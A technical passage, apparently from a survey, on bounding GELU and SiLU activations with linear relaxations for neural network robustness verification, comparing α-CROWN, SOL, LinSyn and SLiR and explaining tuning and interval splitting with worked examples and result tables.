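The lower line changes from the chord to a tangent at u = T(−3) ≈ −0.976. At u ≈ −0.083, the chord's slope reaches f′(−3) = −0.0119 and the chord becomes a sound upper line. Between these two values of u, both lines have to be tangents, so a program that always uses the chord as one of the lines will be wrong.

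For an interval with l ≥ 0, the program can bound f on the mirror image [−u, −l], replace each slope p by 1 − p and keep the intercepts. For instance, the lower line on [−3, −1.3] is the chord −0.0716z − 0.2190, so the lower line on [1.3, 3] is the chord 1.0716z − 0.2190.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* uses the same combinations of chords and tangents in its GELU relaxation, but lists the cases for negative and positive inputs separately. For intervals that contain only the left inflection point, Wilhelm and colleagues instead bound −f, which is convex and then concave like the sigmoid, and negate the resulting bounds.

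### The line with the least area

Where several tangents are sound, the verifier usually uses the one that gives the smallest relaxation area. The area between two lines is the width of the interval times their vertical distance at its midpoint, so the best upper line is the sound one that is lowest at the midpoint, and the best lower line is the sound one that is highest there.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines the lower envelope at a point as the greatest height that any sound lower line reaches there, and the upper envelope as the least height that any sound upper line reaches. By Biktairov and Deshmukh's criterion, the area between a sound line and the activation is smallest exactly when the line meets the corresponding envelope at the interval's midpoint.

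This gives a simple rule for GELU and SiLU. The bound is the tangent at the midpoint if that tangent is sound, and otherwise the tangent at the nearest point where it is sound. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* starts from these tangents and notes that they are optimal in the purely concave case. By the midpoint criterion, they are also optimal in the mixed cases. Beyond the last sound tangent point, the envelope is a straight segment, and the limiting tangent runs along it, so that tangent meets the envelope at the midpoint.

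The adjustment is needed for SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5]. The midpoint, 2, is inside the convex middle, but the tangent there reaches 5.58 at the right end, where the curve is at 5.48. The largest tangent point that gives a sound lower bound is about 1.661. At the midpoint, the tangent from that point has height 1.756 and the chord has height 2.602. Multiplying the difference, 0.846, by the interval's width, 7, gives an area of 5.92 between the two lines, about a quarter of the area from decomposition.

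On [−3, −0.7], both lines need the adjustment. GELU's lower tangent point moves from the midpoint, −1.85, to −0.976, and its upper tangent point moves to −1.903. The area between the lines is only 0.077 because the curve is nearly flat on this interval.

Biktairov and Deshmukh apply their criterion directly to functions that are convex or concave on the whole interval. For other functions, including GELU and Swish, their algorithm SOL approximates the best line from samples:

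1. Divide the interval into cells, and evaluate f at the centre of each.
2. Find the line that lies on or above these sampled values and is lowest at the midpoint.
3. Calculate how much clearance the line needs at each centre to stay above the curve throughout the cell.
4. Split the cells where the clearance falls too far short, and repeat.
5. Raise the final line enough to guarantee that it is sound, while keeping its area within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

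Bounds on the slope and curvature of f determine the clearance. GELU's slope never exceeds 1.1289, so a cell that extends 0.01 on each side of its centre needs a clearance of at most 0.0226. Where the line touches the curve, their slopes are equal, and GELU's maximum curvature of 0.7979 reduces the clearance needed to 0.00004. SOL therefore needs fine cells mainly near the points of contact. SOL can handle a new activation function without a case analysis, but for GELU the rules above give the best line directly, up to the error in the binary search.

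The choice of line affects how many properties a verifier can prove. Kern and colleagues compared methods on convolutional networks, using 100 MNIST images with ε = 8/255 and 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255. The table shows how many instances each method verified with its initial lines, before any tuning to tighten the bounds on the network's output. Their own method, SLiR, finds its initial lines by using gradient descent to reduce the relaxation area.

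| Relaxation | MNIST, GELU | MNIST, Swish | CIFAR-10, GELU | CIFAR-10, Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 64 | 34 | 11 | 2 |
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | 20 | 23 |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | 20 | 24 |
| SLiR | 72 | 76 | 20 | 23 |

LinSyn, SOL and SLiR all aim for a small relaxation area in very different ways, and their counts differ by at most one. Kern and colleagues took SOL's counts from its original paper instead of running it again. The similar results suggest that once the lines are close to the least area, bounding individual neurons more precisely helps little. The larger gap for Swish is consistent with decomposition giving looser bounds, because α-CROWN has its own relaxation for GELU but not for Swish.

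### GELU on [−2, 2]

This interval crosses both inflection points and contains zero, so the upper line is the chord. The curve is at −0.0455 on the left and 1.9545 on the right, which gives a slope of 2/4 = ½. The chord's height at zero is 2 × (Φ(2) − ½) = 0.9545. The midpoint is zero, where the tangent is sound, so the least-area lower line is z/2. Together,

z/2 ≤ GELU(z) ≤ z/2 + 0.9545  for every z in [−2, 2]

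The lines are parallel and 0.9545 apart over a width of 4, so the relaxation area is 3.818. Of this area, 2.278 lies between the chord and the curve, and 1.540 lies between the curve and the lower line.

Other sound tangents give a larger area. The tangent to GELU at t has the intercept −t²·φ(t), because the terms with Φ cancel. On [−2, 2], the area is therefore

4 × ( 0.9545 + t²·φ(t) )

| Tangent point t | Lower line | Relaxation area | Lowest value of the line |
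|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5z | 3.82 | −1.00 |
| −0.7518 | −0.1700 | 4.50 | −0.17 |
| −1.181 | −0.1158z − 0.2770 | 4.93 | −0.51 |

The least-area line falls to −1 at the left end, far below GELU's true minimum. The flat line has a larger area but gives the exact lower limit. To find a neuron's output range, a verifier should therefore use the clipping formula as well as the lines.

SiLU is convex on the same interval because its inflection points are at ±2.3994. The same construction gives a lower bound of z/2 and an upper bound of z/2 + 0.7616, with an area of 3.05 between them.

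### The GELU relaxation of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues added a GELU relaxation with adjustable tangents to α,β-CROWN, which previously had none. It works as follows:

1. If u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0, treat GELU like an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, with an adjustable tangent point.
2. Otherwise, use the chord as the upper line.
3. For the lower line, use binary search to find one tangent that passes through the left end of the curve and another that passes through the right end.
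4. Accept a tangent at any point between these two tangent points as a sound lower line.

Splitting at zero is a good choice. Shi and colleagues use the chord in step 2 without proof, but the gate argument shows it is always sound. The other steps need more precise conditions than the description gives.

An interval on one side of zero may contain no inflection point, although Shi and colleagues state that it contains exactly one. The whole negative half-line contains one, but GELU is convex throughout [−1, 0] and concave throughout [−3, −2]. The two slope comparisons still select the correct chord on these intervals, but there is no limiting tangent to search for, and every point of [l, u] is a valid tangent point.

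Code written to bound the sigmoid needs adjusting for GELU. On the positive side, GELU is convex and then concave, like the sigmoid, but the change occurs at √2 instead of zero, so the code must use that inflection point. On the negative side, GELU is concave and then convex, with the change at −√2, so the code must also work with −f or with the mirror-image interval.

The binary search in step 3 has a subtler problem. Its equation requires the tangent at α to pass through the left end of the curve:

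f′(α)·(α − l) + f(l) = f(α)

Setting α = l always satisfies this equation, because both sides equal f(l). That is the correct limit if l is in the convex middle, but the tangent at l is unsound if l is in the left tail. For l = −2, this tangent is the lower line that DeepPoly's rule wrongly draws. The search must therefore find the other solution, between −√2 and the activation minimum. The corresponding search on the right should stay between 0.7518 and √2. These are gaps in the written description and don't show that the software makes the mistake.

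*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* introduced its more detailed case analysis to improve on this relaxation. It reports bounds that are significantly tighter before tuning but almost the same afterwards. It also reports that GELU relaxations require significantly more computation than ReLU relaxations in auto_LiRPA, the library that implements α-CROWN.

Handwritten cases also take a lot of code. Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN to relax a set of one-input activation functions, compared with 154 for the same set in SLiR, which calculates the position of a bounding line from its slope.

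### Exact envelopes for SiLU and GELU

Wilhelm and colleagues derived the envelopes of SiLU and GELU for deterministic global optimization rather than verification. Engineers often train a network to replace a slow physical model, such as a model of a chemical process, and then use the network to search for the best operating conditions. A global optimizer also has to prove that no other conditions are better by more than a chosen tolerance. To do so, it repeatedly divides the space of possible conditions and uses convex and concave bounds to rule out parts of it.

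If an interval contains both inflection points, the upper envelope is the chord. The lower envelope has three pieces:

- a straight segment from the left end of the curve to the tangent point T(l)
- the curve itself between T(l) and −T(−u)
- a straight segment from −T(−u) to the right end of the curve

On [−2, 2], GELU's lower envelope is straight with slope −0.1158 up to z = −1.181, follows the curve to z = 1.181, and is then straight with slope 1.1158. The area between the upper and lower envelopes is 2.28, compared with 3.82 for the best pair of lines. About three quarters of the extra area is below the two straight pieces, where the line z/2 is well below the envelope.

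Despite this loss, verifiers use exactly two lines per neuron because it is faster. Kern and colleagues explain that two lines let a verifier substitute backwards through the network instead of calling a general linear-programming solver. The envelope's curved piece can't be used in that substitution.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the envelopes on small networks with random weights and two hidden layers of ten neurons. The envelopes gave tighter bounds than treating each factor separately. For most activation functions, the gap between the bounds shrank roughly with the square of the input range's width.

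Envelopes are slower to compute because they require searching for tangent points. On [−3, 3], constructing and evaluating the bounds for SiLU took 1.41 microseconds with the envelope and 0.189 with separate factors. For GELU, the times were 249 and 135 microseconds. Wilhelm and colleagues consider the extra time small compared with the rest of a global optimizer's work. It could matter more in a verifier, which may repeat the calculation many times. At 249 microseconds each, 10,000 GELU neurons processed one after another would take about 2.5 seconds. Looking up T(l) in a table would avoid most of the searching.

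## Tuning the bounding lines to the whole network

A line with a small relaxation area is a good default for one neuron, but a proof depends on the bound at the network's output. Paulsen and Wang note that a verifier would ideally choose the lines that make the output intervals narrowest. They use area instead because the ideal measure involves every neuron at once and is impractical to compute. Verifiers with tunable relaxations approach the ideal by gradient descent. They start from reasonable lines, calculate how a small change in each one affects the output bound, adjust all the lines together, and repeat.

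### When the least-area line is the wrong one

Suppose a neuron receives z in [−2, 2], and z also reaches the output directly, through a connection of weight k that skips the neuron:

h = GELU(z) + k·z + 0.5

The least-area lower line for GELU on this interval is z/2. If k = −½, this line gives a lower bound on h of 0.5, which is the true minimum, while the flat line at −0.17 gives −0.67. If k = 0, the flat line gives the true minimum, 0.33, while z/2 gives −0.5. The neuron and its interval are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them can't give the better line both times. In a real network, other neurons that depend on the same pixels have the same effect as k.

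The error comes mainly from the bounding lines, because backward substitution adds little or none. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver that uses the same two lines per neuron.

For k = 0, a few steps of gradient descent are enough to correct the choice. A lower line of slope m touches GELU at some point t and has intercept −t²·φ(t). While m is positive, the line is lowest at z = −2, so the bound on the output is

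−2m − t²·φ(t) + 0.5

If m increases slightly, the bound changes at the rate −2 − t. The −2 comes from the left end of the line, and the −t from the change in the intercept. This rate is negative, so the slope should decrease. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step changes m by a tenth of the rate:

| Step | Slope m | Touching point t | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.50 |
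| 1 | 0.300 | −0.256 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.126 | −0.511 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.023 | −0.809 | 0.27 |

The second step proves the property. The third overshoots the best slope of zero. Every bounding line in the table is still sound, so the verifier can stop at any step and keep the best bound it has found.

In a full network, automatic differentiation computes these rates for all the lines in one pass. Slopes in successive layers multiply one another, so the search can stop at a combination that is only locally best. The bound is then looser than the best achievable one, but still sound. Robustness for ten classes also requires nine inequalities to hold at once. Kern and colleagues minimize the sum of the violations, which can decrease even if the one inequality that blocks the proof does not improve.

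The lines in early layers also affect the pre-activation intervals of later ones. As the intervals narrow during tuning, the verifier has to recalculate which lines are allowed.

### Moving a tangent point

Shi and colleagues added a GELU relaxation to α-CROWN in which the adjustable number is the point t where the lower line touches the curve. On [−2, 2], gradient descent can move t between −1.181 and 1.181, and the verifier clips any step that would leave this range. The upper line is the chord, which has nothing to adjust.

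A single proof about the limits covers every line the search might try, so each step takes little computation. But someone has to derive the limits for each activation function. α-CROWN has them for GELU but not for Swish, which it decomposes instead.

### Fixing a slope and shifting the line

SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), by Kern and colleagues, adjusts the slope m and calculates the line's height with the offset formula given earlier, which takes the maximum of f(z) − m·z over the interval for an upper line and the minimum for a lower line. Every slope then gives a sound line, so no limits on the slope have to be proved. The offsets must still be computed quickly, because the verifier needs a new one for every neuron at every step.

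For some functions, the offset has an exact formula, because the equation f′(z) = m for the touching points can be solved directly. For the sigmoid, it becomes a quadratic in s = σ(z):

s = ½ ± √(¼ − m),  z = −log(1/s − 1)

HardSwish, an approximation of SiLU that takes less compute, also has a simple solution. The function is 0 for z ≤ −3, z for z ≥ 3, and z(z + 3)/6 in between. On the middle piece, the slope equals m at z = 3m − 3/2. The break points at −3 and 3 are also candidates.

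GELU and SiLU have no such formula. SLiR therefore encloses the curve once, before tuning begins, between two chains of straight segments, and then works with the chains:

1. Starting from the left, make each segment as long as possible while keeping its distance from the curve below about 0.0001.
2. Connect the curve's values at the break points with straight segments.
3. For the upper chain, shift each segment until it is guaranteed to be on or above the curve. For the lower chain, do the same from below.
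4. During tuning, find the offset from the upper chain for upper lines and from the lower chain for lower lines.

The last step takes little computation because f(z) − m·z becomes a straight line on each segment, so its extreme value there is at one of the segment's ends. Neighbouring segments may no longer meet after the shifts, but this doesn't matter because each one only has to enclose its own part of the curve.

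The distance between a curve and its chord grows with the square of the chord's length. For SiLU on [−2, 2], a tolerance of 0.0001 requires about 75 segments, with the shortest near zero, where SiLU bends most. One pair of chains can serve a whole layer if it covers the widest range of any neuron in it, so the number of guaranteed shifts depends on the number of segments, not the number of neurons.

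### Making the segments sound

Ordinary numerical optimization can miss the point where the curve is furthest from a segment, so step 3 needs a method with a guarantee. Kern and colleagues use the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, which requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound L on the function's steepness.

To find a guaranteed lower limit for a function g, the algorithm evaluates it at several points. Between two neighbouring samples a and b, g can fall no faster than L per unit, so it stays above a V whose bottom is at

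(a + b)/2 − (g(b) − g(a))/(2L)

The algorithm evaluates g at the lowest point of the deepest V, replaces that V with two shallower ones, and repeats. It stops when the lowest point of the deepest V is within 0.0001 of g, or after 1,000 rounds. If it reaches the round limit first, the lowest point of the Vs is still a valid lower bound, though a looser one.

SLiR makes two changes to this algorithm. First, it allows a different Lipschitz constant on each part of the curve, which helps where GELU is nearly flat. Second, it changes how g is bounded. The function g is the activation minus a straight line, g(z) = f(z) − γz, and SLiR bounds f first and then subtracts the line. The standard method would use L + |γ| as the constant for g. For GELU and a segment of slope 1, that is 1.1289 + 1 = 2.1289 on both sides of the V. SLiR leaves the left side unchanged but reduces the slope of the right side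 to 0.1289, so the V is much shallower.

### Keeping the slopes useful

Every slope gives a sound line, but only the slopes found on the convex hull of the curve are worth trying. Kern and colleagues prove that if an upper line's slope is larger or smaller than every slope on the hull's upper edge, another sound line is lower everywhere except possibly at one end. The same holds for lower lines and the hull's lower edge, except that the better line is higher.

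The useful range can be narrow. For the log-log function, a relative of the sigmoid, they show an interval on which it runs only from 0.0571 to 0.1248. A learning rate that suits a wide range can jump straight across this one. SLiR therefore adjusts an unrestricted number θ and converts it into a slope with the sigmoid function:

m(θ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ)

Here a_min and a_max are the ends of the useful range. The slope stays within this range for every θ, and a given change in θ changes the slope proportionally less when the range is narrower. In the log-log example, increasing θ by 1 raises the slope by less than 0.017.

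SLiR estimates the hull from the break points of the segments. An error in this estimate can exclude a good slope or admit a poor one, but it cannot make a line unsound, because the offset is calculated separately.

### One slope for SiLU

Take SiLU on [−2, 2] and try the slope m = 0.25 for the lower line. SiLU has this slope at z ≈ −0.523, where its value is −0.1946. The three candidates for the offset are:

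- at z = −2: −0.2384 + 0.5 = 0.2616
- at z = −0.523: −0.1946 + 0.1307 = −0.0639
- at z = 2: 1.7616 − 0.5 = 1.2616

The smallest value is −0.0639, so the lower line is 0.25z − 0.0639. If SLiR uses the segments instead of the exact curve, the two tolerances of 0.0001 can lower the offset to about −0.0641 at worst.

The largest candidate gives the upper line with the same slope, 0.25z + 1.2616. This line is sound but loose: it meets the chord, z/2 + 0.7616, at z = 2 and lies above it everywhere else on the interval, by 1.0 at z = −2. SiLU is convex on this interval, so the chord is the upper edge of the hull, and SLiR allows only the slope ½ for the upper line.

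For the lower line, the slope ranges from −0.0908 to 1.0908, the slopes of SiLU at the two ends of the input interval. The least-area line z/2 has the midpoint slope, at θ = 0, and a slope of 0.25 corresponds to θ ≈ −0.90.

### Two ways to describe the same lines

For GELU on [−2, 2], the hull allows lower lines with slopes from −0.1158 to 1.1158. These two endpoints are the slopes of the tangents at −1.181 and 1.181, the limits in α-CROWN's relaxation. GELU is convex between those points, so each slope in the range corresponds to one tangent point. Both methods use the chord as the upper line. Apart from SLiR's small tolerances, both methods therefore allow the same lines. The same holds on other intervals if the tangent limits are correct.

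The methods can still give different results after a limited number of steps, because they may start from different lines and move through the range differently. At t = −1.181, GELU's curvature is less than a sixth of its value at zero, so a small change in t alters the slope much less there than near zero.

SLiR and α-CROWN start from different lines. SLiR runs 100 steps of gradient descent on the relaxation area of each neuron before using the output. In an appendix on failures of other methods, Kern and colleagues show intervals on which α-CROWN's initial GELU lines enclose a larger area than SLiR's. They give a similar example for tanh, where the area is 7.48 for α-CROWN and 4.54 for SLiR. The appendix doesn't trace the larger GELU areas to a particular rule in α-CROWN, so the cause could be the choice of starting tangent or the way the software handles a case.

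### How many more properties tuning proves

The earlier counts for initial lines come from an experiment in which Kern and colleagues then tuned those lines. The convolutional networks have three hidden layers and 2,608 neurons for MNIST, and four hidden layers and 5,376 neurons for CIFAR-10. The experiment used 100 images per network, skipping any that the network misclassified. No method used branch and bound. Tuning consisted of 20 steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones, and each run had four processor cores.

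Two of the other methods in the comparison calculate lines without tuning them:

- LinSyn fits a line to sampled points of the curve and then asks a constraint solver to prove that the line is sound, shifting it slightly after each failure.
- The example-guided method prepares line templates in advance for groups of similar intervals, and shifts each template far enough to be sound for its whole group.

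The table gives the number of verified instances and the total time in seconds. The last row counts the images for which an attack found no misclassified variant, so it is an upper limit on the number any sound method could verify.

| Method | MNIST, GELU | MNIST, Swish | CIFAR-10, GELU | CIFAR-10, Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, initial | 64 (7 s) | 34 (10 s) | 11 (14 s) | 2 (15 s) |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 70 (3,488 s) | 47 (3,959 s) | 14 (19,465 s) | 5 (16,339 s) |
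| SLiR, initial | 72 (647 s) | 76 (567 s) | 20 (466 s) | 23 (434 s) |
| SLiR, tuned | 75 (5,794 s) | 76 (5,860 s) | 21 (17,880 s) | 23 (18,372 s) |
| Example-guided | 70 (183 s) | 74 (115 s) | 19 (263 s) | 23 (182 s) |
| LinSyn | 72 (1,345 s) | 76 (1,338 s) | 20 (1,803 s) | 23 (1,747 s) |
| Attack found nothing | 92 | 86 | 60 | 61 |

After tuning, SLiR verifies more instances than α-CROWN on all four networks, by five to seven for GELU and 18 to 29 for Swish. The paper's headline figure, up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, matches a comparison with the example-guided method on an MNIST network with LiSHT, the function z·tanh(z), where SLiR verifies 86 instances and the example-guided method verifies 11. For GELU and Swish, SLiR verifies at most 4.6 times as many instances as tuned α-CROWN (23 against 5).

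SLiR has most of its advantage before any tuning. With its initial lines, it verifies more instances than α-CROWN does with tuned lines on every network in the table, and in far less time. On the CIFAR-10 GELU network, it verifies 20 instances in under eight minutes, while tuned α-CROWN verifies 14 in more than five hours. For GELU, α-CROWN narrows the gap by tuning, from eight instances to five on MNIST and from nine to seven on CIFAR-10. More than 20 tuning steps might narrow it further, because both methods have the same lines available.

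Tuning helps SLiR itself very little here, adding three proofs for GELU on MNIST, one for GELU on CIFAR-10, and none for Swish. Kern and colleagues suggest that tuning does less on CIFAR-10 because the pre-activation intervals are narrower, which leaves less choice of slope. The geometry supports this, since SiLU's useful lower slopes on [−0.1, 0.1] run only from 0.45 to 0.55.

More precise least-area lines don't help much either. Biktairov and Deshmukh tightened the tolerance of their sampling method SOL from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ on networks of the same design. This narrowed the output bounds by less than 1 per cent and raised the running time for GELU on MNIST from 100 to 310 seconds. SOL was still faster than LinSyn, which took 430 seconds on the same network in their tests, and the two methods certified about the same share of images (73 per cent for SOL and 72 per cent for LinSyn).

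### What decomposition costs

The results for Swish in α-CROWN show the effect of decomposition, and an older experiment provides a control. When Paulsen and Wang tested auto_LiRPA in 2022, it had no relaxation of its own for either function. It had to break GELU's tanh formula into elementary operations too. They reported these shares of the correctly classified images:

| Network | auto_LiRPA, decomposed | LinSyn, whole function |
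|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% |
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% |

(The CIFAR-10 percentages are higher than the counts in the previous table because the networks classify only about 65 of the 100 images correctly. LinSyn's 31 per cent corresponds to 20 images.)

By 2026, α-CROWN had a GELU relaxation but still decomposed Swish. When Kern and colleagues tested it on the same images and perturbations, its initial count on MNIST had risen to 64 for GELU but was still 34 for Swish. Other parts of the software may also have changed, but because the Swish count stayed the same, the GELU relaxation probably caused nearly all the improvement.

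Decomposed GELU did even worse than decomposed Swish, probably because its formula has more parts. Swish is the product of z and a sigmoid, while the tanh version of GELU contains a cube, a tanh and another product, each of which adds error. auto_LiRPA also took longer on GELU, needing 359 seconds for the MNIST network compared with 15 for the Swish network. Mish shows the same pattern in the newer comparison. After tuning, α-CROWN verified 6 instances on MNIST, compared with 66 for SLiR, and on CIFAR-10 it took more than 21 hours to verify one instance.

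Tuning can repair only part of this damage. Shi and colleagues give products a tunable relaxation of their own, which mixes two sound lower bounds in proportions w and 1 − w. For SiLU on [−2, 2], writing σ for σ(z), the two bounds on z·σ are

0.1192z − 2σ + 0.2384  and  0.8808z + 2σ − 1.7616

With w = ½, the terms in σ cancel, and the lower line is z/2 − 0.7616. Mixing the upper bounds in the same way gives the chord, z/2 + 0.7616. The area between these lines is 6.09. If the verifier uses only one of the two bounds on each side, the area is 8.83.

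Bounding SiLU as a single function gives an area of 3.05, half the best value for the decomposition. Adjusting the sigmoid's lines as well would not help, because no linear lower bound on the product can be higher than −0.7616 at z = 0. Gradient descent can find the best mixture, but the better line z/2 isn't among the available choices. That fits the results for Swish on MNIST, where tuning raises α-CROWN's count from 34 to 47, still far below 76.

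### Which parts of SLiR matter

Kern and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with parts of SLiR removed or simplified. The table shows the instances verified after tuning.

| Version | GELU | Swish | LiSHT | Log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75 | 76 | 86 | 32 |
| Standard Lipschitz search | 74 | 76 | 86 | 31 |
| Only the shallower V added | 74 | 77 | 86 | 32 |
| Only local Lipschitz constants added | 74 | 76 | 86 | 32 |
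| Wider slope limits, no hull | 74 | 76 | 79 | 25 |
| Slope adjusted directly, no sigmoid | 74 | 76 | 86 | 24 |

For GELU and Swish, no change alters the number of verified instances by more than one. One simplified version verifies one more Swish instance than the full version, so a difference of one is weak evidence that a component helps. The hull and the sigmoid conversion are important for log-log, whose useful slopes can lie in a very narrow range. The hull also matters for LiSHT.

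Removing the hull saves time, because SLiR otherwise recalculates it for every neuron at each step. Without it, the GELU run dropped from 5,095 to 3,389 seconds but produced one fewer proof, and the Swish run dropped from 5,259 to 3,819 seconds with no loss of proofs.

Using segments may also mean that slightly fewer instances are verified. GELU and Swish have no exact version of SLiR to compare with, but the sigmoid does. On a fully connected MNIST network with six layers of 500 sigmoid neurons, both versions verified 29 instances before tuning. After tuning, the version with exact offsets verified 33 and the version with segments verified 31. With tanh, both verified 21 after tuning, but the version with segments took more than twice as long.

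### Whether the extra proofs are worth the time

Tuning SLiR's lines for GELU on MNIST takes about half an hour of computation for each additional proof. On CIFAR-10, the single additional proof takes nearly five hours, and for Swish the same effort yields no additional proofs. α-CROWN gains more from tuning because it starts from looser lines. It needs about ten minutes per additional proof for GELU on MNIST and five for Swish. These times are for four processor cores, and a graphics processor could shorten them considerably.

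For these networks, it makes sense to calculate good initial lines for the whole activation function first and tune only the instances that remain unproved. The example-guided method is a good option for checking many images quickly. The number of instances it verifies is within two of SLiR's before tuning, and it takes 115 to 263 seconds per network. However, its templates cover only intervals within [−10, 10], and it falls back on decomposition outside that range. Its bounds can also be loose within the range. For Mish on MNIST, it verified 28 instances, compared with 63 for SLiR before tuning.

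LinSyn would be poorly suited to tuning because every new slope needs another proof from the constraint solver. At its measured speed, forty rounds would take about 15 hours on the MNIST GELU network, while SLiR needs 97 minutes in total. Kern and colleagues caution that LinSyn's times are approximate because they had to replace one of its software libraries.

Even after tuning, SLiR leaves 17 GELU and 10 Swish instances undecided on MNIST, and 39 GELU and 38 Swish instances on CIFAR-10. The attack found no counterexample for them, and the bounds are too loose for a proof. More tuning can't settle all such cases, because every sound line lies on or outside the convex hull of the curve. For fixed pre-activation intervals, no choice of lines can give a better bound than the hulls. Further progress requires narrower intervals, which a verifier can create by splitting the existing ones.

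## Splitting one neuron's interval

To split a neuron, a verifier picks a branching point p inside the pre-activation interval [l, u] and creates two subproblems, one for inputs with z ≤ p and the other for inputs with z ≥ p. Each has a shorter interval and therefore tighter lines bounding the activation. Every input belongs to at least one subproblem, so the property holds if the verifier proves it for both, and the smaller of the two lower bounds is a sound lower bound for the original problem. If a subproblem remains unproved, the verifier can split it again, at the same neuron or another.

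*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) presents this procedure as a general search for the minimum of the network's output. Ordinary minimization discards a subproblem once its lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. Verification only needs the sign of the minimum, so it compares the lower bound with zero instead. The search doesn't require ReLU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers typically split piecewise-linear neurons, but that splitting has also worked for general activation functions.

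### A proof that needs a split

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x. Let the margin be

h = GELU(z₁) − GELU(z₂) − x/2 + 0.2

The true minimum of h is 0.2, at x = 0. A lower bound on h needs a lower line for the first neuron and an upper line for the second. At x = 0, any sound lower line for the first neuron is at most 0, and any sound upper line for the second is at least 0.3413, the height of the chord. The bound on h therefore can't exceed 0.2 − 0.3413 = −0.1413, whatever lines gradient descent finds.

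Splitting the second neuron at zero replaces its upper line with the chord 0.8413z₂ on [0, 1] and the chord 0.1587z₂ on [−1, 0]. Both chords pass through the origin, so the error at x = 0 disappears. In the subproblem with z₂ ≥ 0, a lower line of slope 0.6707 for the first neuron cancels all the terms in x and leaves a bound of 0.1816. In the other subproblem, a slope of 0.3293 gives the same bound. The bound is positive in both subproblems, so the property holds.

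The verifier still has to tune the lines after splitting. If it kept the least-area line z₁/2 for the first neuron, the bound would again be −0.1413 in both subproblems, this time at x = 1 and x = −1.

It also has to split the right neuron. If it had split the first neuron at zero and left the second neuron's interval at [−1, 1], the second neuron's chord would still be at 0.3413 for x = 0, so the bound would not improve. Recomputing the second interval would fix this, because both neurons depend on x. However, Shi and colleagues update only the interval of the neuron they split, since recomputing the others in every subproblem would take too long.

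### Why ReLU is easier

ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split at zero. On [−2, 2], its best pair of lines encloses an area of 4, and after the split the area is zero. Splitting the same neuron again would gain nothing. The search is therefore finite, with at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns for N neurons. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, the search is often much smaller, because the verifier doesn't need to split a neuron whose bounds show that it is always on or always off in a subproblem.

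On [−2, 2], the smallest area that an upper and a lower linear bound on GELU can enclose is 3.82. Splitting the interval at zero reduces the total to 0.54, or 0.272 for each half. On [0, 2], the upper bound is the chord, which is at 0.9772 for z = 1, and the lower bound is the tangent at z = 1, where the curve is at 0.8413. The gap there is 0.1359, and multiplying it by the width of 2 gives the area. The half [−2, 0] has the same area by symmetry. Splitting again at −1 and 1 reduces the total to 0.16. Further splits keep reducing it, but it never reaches zero because GELU is not linear on any interval.

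SiLU behaves similarly. On the same interval, a split at zero reduces its relaxation area from 3.05 to 0.60.

### How fast the gap shrinks

Let w = u − l be the width of the interval and M the largest absolute value of the second derivative f″ on it. At any z in the interval, the distance between the curve and its chord is

½·|f″(ξ)|·(z − l)(u − z)

for some point ξ in the interval. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. This gives

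|f(z) − chord(z)| ≤ M·w²/8

Moving the chord up and down by M·w²/8 therefore gives two sound lines that are M·w²/4 apart, whether the curve is convex, concave or mixed. The area between them is M·w³/4, so the least-area lines enclose at most that much. If the curve is convex throughout the interval, the chord is already a sound upper line, so only the lower line has to move. The distance is then at most M·w²/8 and the area at most M·w³/8.

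Halving an interval divides the upper bound on the distance by four and the bound on the area by eight in each half. The bound on the total area of the two halves is therefore a quarter of the original. *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) uses the term second-order pointwise convergence for relaxations whose gap is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width.

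GELU's second derivative is largest at zero, where it is 0.7979, so in GELU's convex middle the distance is at most 0.0997w². For SiLU, the largest second derivative is 0.5, so the limit is 0.0625w². For Swish, the limit is βw²/16, so neurons with a larger trained β need narrower pieces for the same precision.

On intervals centred at zero, the actual distances for GELU are close to the limit:

| Interval | Width | Distance between the lines | Limit, 0.0997w² |
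|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2 | 0.3413 | 0.3989 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 0.0957 | 0.0997 |
| [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.5 | 0.0247 | 0.0249 |

To keep the distance below 0.001 near zero, the pieces can be at most about 0.10 wide for GELU and 0.126 for SiLU. Cutting [−2, 2] into equal pieces of these widths takes about 40 for GELU and 32 for SiLU.

Wide intervals don't follow the factor of four exactly. The first split of [−2, 2] reduces GELU's area by a factor of seven, and the second round of splits reduces it by a factor of about 3.4. The first split helps more because it falls where the curve bends most.

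### Where to cut

For a function with a constant second derivative, the midpoint is the best place to split. *Compact mixed-integer programming relaxations in quadratic optimization* (2020) proves this for x², using a relaxation bounded by the chord and the tangents at both ends. The relaxation's area on an interval of width w is w³/4. Splitting the interval into n equal pieces gives the smallest possible total area for n pieces, w³/(4n²).

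GELU bends most at zero, where its second derivative is 0.7979. The second derivative falls to 0.2420 at ±1 and changes sign at ±√2. A good branching point therefore tends to lie between zero and the interval's midpoint, which would give two pieces of equal width. The following table gives the total relaxation area for three intervals of width 4, using the least-area lines on every piece.

| Branching point | [−2, 2] | [−3, 1] | [−1, 3] |
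|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 3.82 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Midpoint | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
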